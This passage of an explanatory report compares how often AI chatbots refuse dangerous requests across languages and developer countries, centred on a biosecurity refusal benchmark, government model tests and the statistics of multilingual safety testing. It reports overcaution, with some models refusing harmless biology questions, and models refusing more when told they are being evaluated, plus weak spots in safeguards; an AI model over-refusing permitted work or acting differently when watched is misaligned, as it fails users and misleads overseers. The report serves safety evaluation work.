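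Models that refused one kind of harm mostly refused the others too, which fits the single internal signal in open-weight models. This pattern also makes extrapolating from ordinary crimes to pathogens a little more reasonable, though on the second set of prompts the evidence only just passed the researchers' threshold.

Zhang and colleagues also hid some of the results and checked whether the formula could predict them. The formula scored 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it still scored 0.875 when they hid all the results for one language. Whether a response is safe therefore seems to depend much more on the model and the prompt than on the language.

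### Misread requests and bad translations

A model that misreads a request may miss what is dangerous about it and answer. If this were the main cause, the gap should shrink as models improve in a language, and many of the answers given in place of refusals should be irrelevant. The older findings fit this explanation. *The Language Barrier* reported less relevant answers in languages with little training text, and in Dahir's Somali test, gibberish replaced most of the missing refusals.

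Misunderstanding the prompt explains much less in Chinese or Arabic. Zhang and colleagues found that Grok plainly failed to understand about 2% of prompts across Javanese, Swahili and Bengali. Allowing for this changed its failure rates by less than one percentage point. GPT-4.1 mini showed no such misunderstandings in Chinese or Arabic. But this check finds only obvious confusion, and a model could understand every word of an Arabic request and still miss a euphemism.

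Sometimes a model answers in another language because the translation has changed the question. Native speakers rated 945 of the translated prompts, in Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and found noticeable problems or worse in 11%, although the set had been presented as the work of native translators. In Chinese, a question about drugging somebody's drink had become one about secretly drinking it. A model that answers the Chinese version has done nothing very dangerous, but a tester who looks only at the English original will record a failure.

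Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ across all the prompts, so bad translations are unlikely to create a large average gap between English and Chinese. But they were much more common among the extreme values of τ, so they can easily mislead a tester who looks at only a handful of prompts, which is all a general safety test offers on biology.

Even a perfect translation can change how a request comes across. Native speakers judged that 12 of 30 well-translated prompts with a very high τ involved something foreign to the culture or sounded less threatening in the new language. Many of the 12 concerned American institutions or ethnic insults. This should affect questions about viruses less, but those questions depend more on exact technical terms.

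### When the filter fails

Filters could also have a language gap, because developers train them on examples of dangerous and harmless text, which are scarce outside English. Krasnodębska and colleagues cite a 2025 review in which 113 of 144 public safety datasets were entirely in English. If filters cause the gap, it should appear in the finished product and disappear when a tester runs the model without them.

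Hardly anyone has published figures on how often a company's filters block requests in different languages. Zhang and colleagues counted the requests that xAI's service blocked and, separately, those that Grok itself refused. Out of 50,400 requests in each language, the service blocked 304 in English, 410 in Bengali, 245 in Javanese and 114 in Swahili. It blocked less than 1% in every language, and did not consistently block more in English than in the others. The researchers give no counts for Chinese or Arabic, and few of the prompts were about biology, where companies use their strictest filters.

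The repairs are different too. If the model itself answers dangerous requests in Arabic, the developer has to retrain it, and risks making it less helpful to Arabic speakers. If only the filter fails, the developer can replace the filter without changing the model, and the fix applies at once to everyone who uses the company's service.

A developer without enough Arabic examples could also translate each request into English and run the English filter on the translation. Wang and colleagues used a similar method to grade their models' answers. But translating a request into English can soften it, just as translating it out of English can. The filter would then check a harmless English sentence while the model answered the dangerous Arabic original.

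## Do chatbots built in China and the Arab world refuse dangerous biology questions less often?

Chinese models refuse dangerous biology questions far less often than the strictest American models, but so do several other American models and every French model in the same test. All the Chinese models in that test have open weights, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from where their developers are based. There is too little evidence to answer the question for Arab-built models.

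### A test made for biology

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, published the test, BioTIER, in July 2026. It has 542 prompts in three sets (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, *BioTIER*, 2026). Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote every prompt by hand, and SecureBio kept only those its reviewers agreed on after three rounds.

| Set | Prompts | What SecureBio thinks a model should do |
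|---|---|---|
| The most dangerous topics | 249 | Refuse |
| Dual-use research (legitimate work that someone could misuse) | 149 | Refuse the public, answer vetted scientists |
| Harmless biology | 144 | Answer |

The first two sets together contain the 398 prompts that a public chatbot should refuse. Sixty of the harmless prompts are deliberately borderline, such as questions about the history and politics of biological weapons.

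Between April and June 2026, SecureBio ran every prompt ten times on each of 52 models from ten developers. Four of the developers are Chinese: DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes Qwen), Moonshot (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM). SecureBio counted a request as refused if the developer's service blocked it. Otherwise, three small American models read the answer and voted on whether it contained what the user had asked for. A warning followed by the requested information counted as an answer, and vague or loosely related information counted as a refusal. The three judges agreed on about 96% of the answers they graded.

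Nobody checked whether the answers were correct, so Marshall and colleagues treat the scores as a measure of each model's refusal policy and as an upper limit on how much dangerous information it gives away. The scores also depend on SecureBio's judgment about what models should refuse. A developer might reasonably think that the public should have access to some of the dual-use material, and its model would lose marks for providing it. Several AI companies that the paper doesn't name helped pay for the benchmark, though SecureBio says its funders had no say in the prompts or the analysis.

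The example prompts in SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* are in English, and the researchers say they did not test prompts in other languages, though they plan to. The results can therefore be used to compare models by origin but not by prompt language. Testing only in English could also be unfair to some Chinese models. DeepSeek's models were less safe in English than in any other language in the ten-language study by Zhang, Patel and colleagues, so they might refuse more of BioTIER's questions in Chinese.

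### The scores

Refusal rates on the 398 prompts ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Eight versions of Claude refused more than 90% of the prompts. Most of OpenAI's GPT-5 models and xAI's Grok models refused between about 65% and 80%.

GLM 5.2 had the highest average refusal rate of the Chinese models, at 33.4%. Kimi K2.5, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro all fell below 30%. The paper doesn't give exact averages for these three, but its appendix has enough data to calculate the share of the 398 prompts that each model refused in at least seven of its ten runs. This share is slightly lower than the average refusal rate (29% for GLM 5.2, for example). The table gives it for the 11 models that SecureBio lists as open-weight.

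| Open-weight model | Developer's country | Prompts refused in at least 7 of 10 runs | Share of 398 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss 120B (OpenAI) | United States | 164 | 41% |
| GPT-oss 20B (OpenAI) | United States | 129 | 32% |
| GLM 5.2 | China | 114 | 29% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | China | 106 | 27% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | China | 101 | 25% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 76 | 19% |
| Kimi K2.6 | China | 74 | 19% |
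| Qwen3 235B Thinking | China | 61 | 15% |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | 55 | 14% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | United States | 45 | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | China | 19 | 5% |

The eight Chinese models average 19% on this measure and the three American models average 28%. This gap is much smaller than the one between DeepSeek and Claude, and it comes entirely from OpenAI's two models. Meta's Llama refused fewer prompts than seven of the eight Chinese models.

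One permissive model is also nearly as useful to a malicious person as all the models combined. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 prompts, while all 52 models together answered 388. The leading closed American models from Google, OpenAI and xAI also answered around 60% of the prompts between them in July, and adding Claude Opus 4.8 did not raise that share.

Of the 52 models, 36 answered every prompt on one theme, whose name SecureBio withholds. These included all eight Chinese models. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered half of the prompts on that theme. This weakness evidently has little to do with where a model was built.

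### Is it because they are Chinese?

A developer's nationality alone is a poor predictor of these scores. The three models from Mistral, a French company, refused between 9.1% and 10.2% of the prompts, less than most of the Chinese models. Google's Gemini 2.5 models refused about 9% to 12%, and OpenAI's GPT-4 series refused 11% to 26%. Claude Sonnet 4, from the company with the highest scores, refused only 28.1%, less than GLM 5.2.

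Model age explains some of this gap, because newer models tend to refuse more. Google's refusal rate rose from about 9–12% in the 2.5 series to 45–54% in the 3 series, and OpenAI's from 11–26% in the GPT-4 series to 47–73% in the GPT-5 series. Chinese models' rates rose too. On the count in the table, DeepSeek went from 5% to 19% between V3.1 and V4 Pro, and Qwen from 15% to about 26%, although the newer models are not always direct successors to the older ones. So part of the gap may be a delay, with Chinese models now refusing roughly as often as Google's and OpenAI's did a generation ago.

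But GLM 5.2 came out only in June 2026, so its age doesn't explain its low score. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing body, rates it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025 (*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026). GPT-5.2 refused 65% of BioTIER's prompts in at least seven of ten runs, while GLM 5.2 refused 29%.

Model size explains even less. Some of the Chinese models are very large, and Qwen3.5, with 397 billion parameters, refused fewer prompts than the 20-billion-parameter version of GPT-oss. Within the GPT-5 family, the "nano" model refused more than the larger "mini" (59.6% against 46.9%). Small models do often refuse less than larger ones in the same family. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, refused 41.1% of prompts, against over 90% for the recent Opus models.

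Open weights are the most serious rival explanation, because SecureBio lists all eight Chinese models as open-weight. No open-weight model from any country refused as many as half of the prompts. The closed models' scores may be partly due to filters outside the models themselves. The paper doesn't say whether SecureBio reached the Chinese models through their developers' own services, so some of them may have had such filters too.

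The sample contains no closed Chinese model, so it can't show whether differences in refusal rates come from a model's country of origin or from its open weights. The best available comparison is among open-weight models, where the company matters more than the country. OpenAI trained GPT-oss 120B to refuse 47.1% of the prompts without relying on outside filters, so a Chinese developer could presumably do better than 33% with open weights if it made this a priority. Meta did not make it a priority with Llama 3.3, and on this evidence Mistral, which SecureBio does not list among the open-weight developers, has barely tried.

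Companies also protect some of their models more than others. Anthropic concentrates its strongest biological safeguards on its most capable models, which is why Claude Sonnet 4 refused far less often than Claude Opus 4, a model of the same generation that refused just over 90% of the questions. An average for "American models" would not show this difference between one company's models.

A leading Chinese model will probably answer a dangerous biology question asked in English. But I would be wary of inferring that it is permissive because it is Chinese, since that would lead a regulator to overlook permissive models built elsewhere, such as Mistral's.

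### Scores that moved within weeks

SecureBio retested four leading models on 2 July 2026 with the same prompts and scoring. Three had changed a great deal since May.

| Model | Refusal rate in May | Refusal rate on 2 July | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% | −12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% | −15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% | +28 |

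None of Gemini's refusals came from Google's filters in May, but nearly all of them did in July, so Google had evidently added a filter around the model. The reasons for the other two changes are less clear.

By July, GPT-5.5 was only about five points above GPT-oss 120B, an open-weight model from the same company. A ranking can therefore be out of date a month later, and differences of 10 or 15 points between models that SecureBio tested on different dates deserve little weight. But the gap of more than 60 points between the top Claude models and the best Chinese model is much too large to dismiss for that reason.

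SecureBio did not re-run any Chinese model. Scores for open-weight models should be steadier if the tester runs the same downloaded copy, since nobody else can alter it. The disadvantage is that Z.ai can't raise the refusal rate of GLM 5.2 copies that people have already downloaded, whereas Google could raise Gemini's by 28 points for everyone using its service.

### Do Chinese models refuse fewer harmless questions?

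On the 144 harmless prompts, most of the 52 models, including seven of the eight Chinese ones, gave proper answers more than 98% of the time. The eighth, Kimi K2.5, scored between 95.3% and 97.8%, as did several American models. It was therefore more cautious than most models about harmless questions, even though it answered most of the dangerous ones.

Claude models, by contrast, refused too many harmless questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% of the harmless prompts and Claude Opus 4.7 only 78.7%. Many of the questions they wrongly refused were on topics close to dangerous ones, such as the evolution of pathogens, but both models also refused some about protein engineering. A biologist with legitimate questions in these areas might well find a Chinese model more useful and so have a reason to switch.

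When Gemini's refusal rate on dangerous prompts rose by 28 points, its answers to harmless ones changed by no more than about two points. Marshall and colleagues take this as evidence that developers can improve safety without over-refusing. It is more convincing than a comparison between companies would be, because the change happened in the same model within weeks.

### What American testing found

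CAISI tested GLM 5.2 on its own private set of sensitive biology questions. The model answered them less often than the other Chinese models in the test, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, but much more often than the American ones, GPT-5.5 and three versions of Claude Opus. Its answers also contained more of the requested detail than the American models' answers did. CAISI shows the rates only in charts and, like SecureBio, did not grade the answers for accuracy.

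The models ranked in the same order on both tests, even though the questions were different: the leading American models came first, then GLM, then DeepSeek and Kimi. It is therefore unlikely that GLM ranked above DeepSeek and Kimi only because of the prompts SecureBio used.

However, CAISI's comparison does not separate a model's origin from its openness. CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, with filters switched on, including any specialised classifiers for biology. It downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers without filters. CAISI acknowledges this and warns that Z.ai's own service might give different results. It reasons that the models would behave this way if someone hosted them privately. That makes the comparison fair for judging risk, but not for judging whether Z.ai trains its models less carefully than Anthropic does.

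CAISI also tried publicly known methods of tricking models into answering, which often made GLM 5.2's responses less detailed. This is mildly reassuring about the model's training, but as CAISI points out, people can remove an open-weight model's refusals altogether, so the test results show only the minimum amount of possible misuse.

American testing of Chinese models has not been systematic. A former leader of AI diplomacy at the State Department calls it "slow and sporadic" in Just Security, and says that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release but the government didn't release the results for months. More recently, CAISI and the British institute jointly assessed the hacking abilities of Moonshot's Kimi K3, and CAISI reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. This doesn't prove that the model would help with a pathogen, since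 a model's refusals can be inconsistent even within one field. GLM 5.2 refused most overtly malicious hacking requests but never refused a task that involved developing an exploit step by step.

### What Chinese laboratories and rules cover

Chinese researchers have also assessed biological risk. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a large research institute where most of Ning's team works, published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, an assessment of 18 models from China, the United States and France. It sorts models into three zones: green for those acceptable for routine release, yellow for those that need stronger safeguards and controlled release, and red for those whose developers should suspend development or release.

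The biology tests measured how well models found mistakes in laboratory protocols, and their hazardous knowledge and reasoning. The testing of hazardous knowledge and reasoning also took into account whether a model refused inappropriate requests. No model reached the red zone. For biology and chemistry, the laboratory said it could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone, and that a firmer conclusion would need more detailed work on how an attack might happen. This finding is about models in general and does not single out those from China.

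The February 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* assesses five areas, including hacking, manipulation and self-replication, but no longer covers biology. All the models in the 2025 edition are now old, so the same biology tests on newer models would have been useful.

China's binding rules on chatbots mostly cover subjects other than biological weapons. The interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services for the public in mainland China. They ban content that endangers national security or promotes terrorism, among other things. A 2024 technical standard from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, turned this into a refusal test. Under the standard, a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer. The required topics in the first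 set are mainly political and social, such as subversion, terrorism and discrimination. The standard mentions biological weapons in a general warning about misuse but does not make them a separate category.

In principle, then, a Chinese chatbot can pass with a refusal rate of 95% and still answer most of BioTIER's prompts. A plain request for help with an attack might count as terrorism, but a technical question about how a virus enters cells probably wouldn't. The measures also do little to restrain somebody abroad who downloads the weights and runs the model privately.

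Evidence from political topics suggests that Chinese developers control their models closely where the rules require it, and mostly in Chinese. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from November 2025, agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Agreeing with propaganda is different from refusing a question, but if training on one subject can have such different effects by language, an English test of a Chinese model may not show how it behaves in Chinese.

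Voluntary standards in China do cover biology. Concordia AI, which specialises in AI safety and governance, and Z.ai, the developer of GLM, jointly wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It includes biological threats among its "red lines", the outcomes that should stop a release. Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because its developer can't monitor users or withdraw it. They also want developers to test what a model can do after somebody has deliberately trained it to stop refusing.

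This is a stricter standard than a refusal rate, and judging by GLM 5.2, Z.ai's recent practice fell short of it. Z.ai was more careful with the next model, GLM 5.3. According to Tse and colleagues, it first gave access to vetted security partners, then offered the model more widely through its own service, and published the weights only after completing safety evaluations. Neither SecureBio's paper nor CAISI's report covers GLM 5.3, so they don't show whether it refuses more biology questions than GLM 5.2.

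The same framework recommends removing hazardous material from the training data, since users can't easily add knowledge that a model never learned. If Chinese developers did this, a low refusal rate would matter less.

### Arab-built models

None of BioTIER's ten developers is Arab. The tests that do cover Arab-built models use Arabic prompts and measure safety in general.

The best-known set of Arabic safety questions comes from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. *Testing LLMs safety in Arabic from two perspectives* (2025) describes the set, which has nearly 5,800 questions. Native speakers translated some of them from a Chinese dataset into English and then into Arabic, replacing Chinese names and events with Arab ones. Native Arabic speakers wrote about 3,000 others on matters specific to the region. The six risk areas include malicious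 uses and hazardous information, but none is specifically about biology.

The researchers tested five models: GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMA3, Alibaba's Qwen2, Jais and AceGPT. Jais comes from MBZUAI and the Emirati company Inception, and AceGPT comes from institutions in Shenzhen, China, and Saudi Arabia. GPT-4o gave the fewest harmful responses, about 3,500, followed by Jais with nearly 4,000. LLaMA3 gave the most, over 5,700.

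These totals are not refusal rates. For some questions, the researchers judged each answer twice, once from a government's point of view and once from the opposition's, so an answer that denied official corruption could be rated harmful from one and safe from the other. LLaMA3's total is nearly as large as the number of questions, which suggests that some answers were counted twice.

GPT-4o was also the judge, and it rated itself the safest model. When the developers of a later Jais model repeated the test for *Jais 2* (2026), again with GPT-4o as judge, they checked a random sample by hand and found that many answers it had labelled unsafe were harmless. They had an interest in this conclusion, since it makes their own model look better, but it fits other evidence that model judges can perform badly outside English. The totals therefore probably make all five models look more dangerous than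 they are.

A more recent test, *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026), does include weapons. It tests models such as Fanar, from Qatar, and ALLaM, from Saudi Arabia, on 8,270 harmful prompts, each written in formal Arabic and in Egyptian, Syrian, Saudi, Lebanese and Moroccan Arabic. One of its 12 categories covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, so results for that category can't show how a model handles biology alone.

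The models ranked in roughly the same order for safety across the six kinds of Arabic, but a model's results in formal Arabic did not predict whether it would do better or worse in dialect. People mainly speak and chat in dialect, so a single score for "Arabic" could miss a weakness that most users would encounter. This may matter less for technical questions about pathogens, which scientists would probably write in formal Arabic or English.

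Abdelnasser and colleagues also found that the developers of Fanar and ALLaM, when publicly describing their safety training, stress fitting Arab language and culture more than preventing particular harms. The researchers conclude that Arabic models mostly inherit their safeguards from work done in English. If so, an Arab-built model might behave much like the foreign or multilingual model whose data or methods it borrowed, and it would be reasonable to test that model first.

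Jais shows why testing the parent model isn't enough. The six models in *Jais 3* (2026) are adaptations of K2 Horizon, a family of open models from MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models. The developers trained K2 Horizon further on large amounts of Arabic, and they note in their report that extra training can weaken a model's refusals even when the material is harmless. A good score on a general safety test wouldn't show how a model handles dangerous biology questions either. The small Llama and Qwen models in Dahir's study refused nearly all harmful requests in English, but other models from both families did poorly on BioTIER.

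The largest Jais 3 model has 375 billion parameters, and its developers say it is competitive with Claude Sonnet 5 in Arabic. They have published the weights of all six models and of versions from every stage of their training. This helps researchers, but some of the earlier versions may refuse dangerous questions less often than the finished ones. That gives SecureBio a good reason to add Jais, Fanar and Falcon to BioTIER. The first runs could use the English prompts, which would at least allow a fair comparison with the Chinese and American models.

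### How far behind are the permissive models?

A low refusal rate is most dangerous in a model that knows a lot. SecureBio, citing the research group Epoch AI, says closed models lead open ones by about four months. CAISI's comparison of GLM 5.2 with GPT-5.2 implies a lead of about six months overall, and its hacking tests imply about four. These estimates are at the short end of the four to eight months that the British institute gave in late 2025.

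All of them are averages over many skills, and the lag is smaller for scientific knowledge than for other things. The table shows CAISI's capability scores and the number of BioTIER prompts that each model refused in at least seven of ten runs. GPQA Diamond and FrontierScience contain difficult questions in biology, chemistry and physics, while PortBench tests programming.

| Model | BioTIER prompts refused | GPQA Diamond | FrontierScience | PortBench |
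|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94% | 90.9% | 79.5% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.5 (May) | 66% | 95.5% | 79.0% | 78.0% |
| GLM 5.2 | 29% | 91.4% | 74.5% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 19% | 90.4% | 73.5% | 43.8% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro is far behind the American models at programming. It matches Claude Opus 4.8 on GPQA Diamond and trails it by six points on FrontierScience, where each score has a margin of error of about three points. The two models seem to have similar general science knowledge, but one refuses nearly every BioTIER prompt and the other answers about four fifths of them.

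Neither science test covers virology or laboratory work, so DeepSeek could still be well behind in the knowledge that matters most for a weapon. The most permissive model, DeepSeek-V3.1, is also weaker, scoring 79.3% on GPQA in CAISI's earlier evaluation, compared with 86.9% for GPT-5. Its successor, V4 Pro, refuses more, but its refusals have not kept pace with its knowledge. It has nearly closed the gap with Claude in general science, but still lets through more than 300 of SecureBio's 398 dangerous prompts in English.

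## How could a test settle the question for biology?

Nobody appears to have published refusal rates for the same dangerous biology requests in English, Chinese and Arabic. A government institute could measure them with existing methods. SecureBio has suitable prompts in English, and researchers who study more ordinary harms have tested models with matched requests in several languages. Avoiding a false result would be harder, because a careless translation, inaccurate grading of the answers or a filter update between runs can easily produce a gap of several percentage points.

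### Which models, and whose Arabic?

The tester should put every request to every model in English, Mandarin and Arabic. If the models come from America, China and the Arab world, this covers all nine combinations of language and origin, so the tester can separate the effects of the two. The tester should also compare open-weight models only with each other, and finished apps only with other finished apps.

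Testing one model on more requests measures its language gap more precisely, but a claim about Chinese models in general requires testing models from more developers. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on English prompts about protein design and related research. They found no significant difference between ten American and six Asian models in how often they refused harmless prompts, but acknowledge that they could have missed a moderate one. They also estimated that the odds of refusal were 21 times higher for Anthropic's models than for the others. The 95% interval was 15 to 30 when they allowed for similarities between answers to the same prompt, and 6 to 78 when they allowed for similarities between answers from the same model. The wider interval is the right one for a claim about developers. There are so few Arab developers that it may be better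 to describe their models individually.

For technical questions, formal Arabic is a sensible choice for the main set. Since results in formal Arabic don't predict results in dialect, the tester could add a smaller set in Egyptian or Gulf Arabic. Scientists in many Arab countries study in English or French, so the tester should ask working biologists which foreign terms they would keep in an Arabic sentence. For Chinese, the main set could use Mandarin in the simplified characters of the mainland, with a smaller set in the traditional characters of Taiwan and Hong Kong.

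No tester can cover every language this thoroughly. In its July 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum suggests three tiers: full testing for a few high-priority languages, basic testing for others, and a minimum safety floor for languages with little training text. It would choose the high-priority languages partly by how many people speak them and where people likely to cause harm are active. Mandarin and Arabic should qualify on number of speakers alone.

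### Writing the requests

A test needs to pair each hazardous request with a harmless version of the same task. *RefusalBench* has 47 sets of three prompts that differ only in the target protein. The first prompt in each set uses a harmless human protein, the second a protein from a serious pathogen, and the third a toxin or a protein from an organism under the strictest controls. *RefusalBench* also reports that neither the length of the prompts nor their general vocabulary revealed the risk level. With such sets in each language, a tester can see whether a model that refuses less in Arabic is worse at recognising danger there or simply less cautious about everything.

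A test should pair each harmful request with a harmless variant of it, rather than use two unrelated lists. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) gave four open-weight models 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests in English and five Indian languages. This is close to the design that biology needs, but the harmless requests came from a different collection and were not variants of the harmful ones. A model might easily tell such lists apart and still fail to distinguish a harmful question from a harmless one about the same virus.

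The translators must know biology as well as the language, because a wrong technical term can turn a dangerous request into nonsense. One specialist could translate each request and a second, who hasn't seen the original, could translate it back, so that a third can compare the two English versions. Automatic scoring, which Garg and colleagues used for their harmful translations, is not enough because it measures accuracy and fluency but not whether a request is still harmful.

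Even a good translation may not be what an Arabic-speaking scientist would have written, so the Forum favours items written in the target language from the start. But if an Arabic item has no English version, nobody can calculate a gap from it. One solution is to write half the items in Arabic or Chinese and translate those into English. If the gap appears only among items that began in English, translation is the likely cause.

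Using a chatbot to translate the prompts would create another bias. Garg and colleagues had to drop one prompt because their translation model refused to translate it into Hindi. Such refusals would probably be more common in a set of biology prompts, and they would remove the most blatant requests.

### Running the test

The tester should examine the bare model and the deployed product separately, because a refusal can come from either the model itself or the company's filter. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents biological research tasks and recorded which of the two had refused. On legitimate tasks, the filter around GPT-5.5 blocked 40% of attempts, while the model itself declined 4%.

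The 4% is not the model's own refusal rate, because nobody knows what the model would have done with the requests the filter blocked. Only the developer can switch off the filter on a closed model, so an outside tester needs its cooperation to measure that rate. Without it, the tester can still measure what an ordinary user gets, but can't tell which layer to repair.

The standing instructions given to a model also have to be equivalent in every language. Weidener and colleagues tested five models with several sets of instructions. Amazon's Nova Pro refused none of the biology prompts under three of the sets, but refused 86.7% when told to refuse if in doubt. Claude Opus 4.7 refused between 94% and 100% under every set. An instruction that sounds stricter in Arabic than in English could therefore create or hide a gap between the two languages.

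Any sign that a request is part of a test could distort the result. Garg and colleagues told their models, in the language of the request, that they were taking part in a scored safety evaluation. Refusals of harmful requests rose by an average of 10.6 points in English and 14.4 in the Indian languages. For one model, Qwen3-32B, this shrank the average gap between languages from about 12 points to about 3. The tester should leave out such cues and make the requests look like ordinary use.

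Length limits are easier to overlook. The same content often takes more tokens (the units in which models process text) in other scripts, so a limit that suits English may cut off answers in those scripts. This happened to 12% to 22% of Qwen2.5-72B's answers to harmful requests in Tamil, Telugu and Kannada, but to none in English. A similar problem may arise when a judge can't process long answers in full. *AfriGuard* (2026) reports higher refusal rates in African languages with its own evaluator than with an older one, and suggests that this is partly because the new one can process longer text.

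Testers should send all versions of a request to a model within minutes of each other and in random order. SecureBio saw refusal rates change by as much as 28 points within weeks, so a tester who ran the English requests in May and the Arabic ones in July might mistake a filter update for a language gap.

Testers should also submit each request several times, because models don't always give the same answer. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends repeated sampling and advises against lowering a model's randomness merely to get steadier scores. But ten answers to one request are not ten independent pieces of evidence, because a model that complies with a request once will probably do so again. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research finding that typical testing software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small. To account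 for related answers, it calculates uncertainty by resampling whole questions, keeping all the answers to each question together.

It also compares a model with itself as a check. A tester could do the same by running the English set twice and counting how often the verdict changes. If the verdict changes more often between English and Arabic, only the excess can be attributed to Arabic.

### Is a four-point gap real?

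Suppose a tester gives one model the same 400 dangerous requests in English and in Arabic, and people who know both languages read all the answers. The figure of 400 is invented.

| | Refused in Arabic | Answered in Arabic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Refused in English** | 356 | 24 | 380 |
| **Answered in English** | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| **Total** | 364 | 36 | 400 |

The model refuses 95% of the requests in English and 91% in Arabic, a gap of 4 points. The 356 requests that it refuses in both languages and the 12 that it answers in both can't show which language is safer. McNemar's test, which both Garg's and Weidener's teams used for comparisons of this kind, looks only at the other 32:

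(24 − 8)² / (24 + 8) = 8.0

If language made no difference, a value above 3.84 would occur about 5% of the time, and a value of 8.0 or more only about 0.5%. So there is probably a gap, but its size is uncertain. The standard error of the gap is √(32 − 16²/400) / 400, or 1.4 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 1.3 to 6.7 points.

If the tester had used a different set of 400 requests in each language, the interval would have been wider, from about 0.5 to 7.5. Matching the precision of the paired test that way would take about 660 requests per language. With paired requests, the tester can also see that someone who can write in both languages gets an answer to 44 of them, more than in either language alone.

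The number of requests needed depends on the smallest gap that matters. If the two languages give different results on 8% of requests, as here, a tester needs about 390 requests for an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point gap, and nearly 1,600 for a 2-point gap. SecureBio's 398 dangerous prompts would be about enough to detect a 4-point gap but far too few for a 2-point gap.

Testing many models and languages raises the chance of a false alarm. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, can correct for this with Holm's method, which sets a stricter threshold as the number of comparisons grows. If the result above were the strongest of twelve, it would narrowly fail, because its p-value is 0.47% and the threshold would be about 0.42%.

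Failing to find a gap doesn't prove that there isn't one. A tester who wants to reassure people should decide beforehand how large a gap would be acceptable, say 3 points, and claim success only if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within that limit.

### When the judge creates the gap

Suppose the model refuses the same 380 of 400 requests in both languages, a refusal rate of 95%. A model judge classifies every English response correctly but mistakes 5% of the Arabic refusals, or 19 of them, for real answers. The reported refusal rate is then 95% in English and 90.25% in Arabic, and the 4.75-point gap comes entirely from the judge's errors.

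The statistical test makes this worse because it accounts only for chance and can't detect a biased judge. All 19 differences point the same way, so McNemar's statistic is 19.0, which looks like much stronger evidence of a gap than in the first example, where the gap was real.

An error of 5% is modest, given that the judge in the governments' exercise disagreed with people on nearly a fifth of Japanese answers. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) had five models judge various tasks in 25 languages. Agreement between each model's judgments across languages averaged about 0.3, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and neither larger models nor multilingual training reliably improved it. In one case from *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), a judge called an English answer safe but its Hindi translation unsafe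 for lacking a warning, although the English had no warning either.

A second model judge may not reveal the first judge's errors. In the study by Garg and colleagues, two judges from different companies agreed on 93.9% of Telugu answers. But a native speaker who checked 320 of the first judge's Telugu labels rejected 68 of them. In all 68, the judge had recorded a refusal where the speaker saw compliance. Such errors would hide a real gap between languages. Four prompts accounted for 46 of the rejections, and there was only one reviewer, so the judge's error rate in Telugu may be lower than this suggests.

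Weidener and colleagues found a worse failure while testing different instructions. One of their three judges gave the label "non-responsive" to 58.1% of the answers it read, including long technical ones. When that label was counted as a refusal, DeepSeek-R1 seemed to refuse 93.3% of prompts if given no instructions and 77.2% if told to be careful. When the label was not counted, the rates were 15.0% and 31.1%, so the instruction seemed to increase refusals instead of reducing them.

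A tester can correct for a judge's errors after measuring them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a formula from medical screening. Applied to refusals, it is:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of real refusals that the judge labels as refusals, and specificity is the share of real answers that it labels as answers. In the example, sensitivity in Arabic is 0.95 and specificity is 1. The corrected refusal rate is therefore 0.9025 / 0.95, or 95%, which removes the false gap.

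The formula also shows why the judge must be checked separately in each language. Different error rates between languages can create a gap where none exists, while equal error rates only make a real gap look smaller. If both kinds of error occur at a rate of 5% in each language, a 4-point gap appears as 3.6 points.

The correction is only as accurate as the human labels it relies on. If native speakers check 100 real Arabic refusals to estimate the judge's sensitivity, that estimate alone adds about 4 points of uncertainty either way, as much as the gap in the first example. Checking 1,000 reduces this to about 1.3 points. For a single run of 400 requests, having people read every answer would be simpler. But testing 400 hazardous requests and their twins in three languages, with ten repeats and nine models, would produce 216,000 answers, which is too many to grade without a judge.

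### Why the highest refusal rate can mislead

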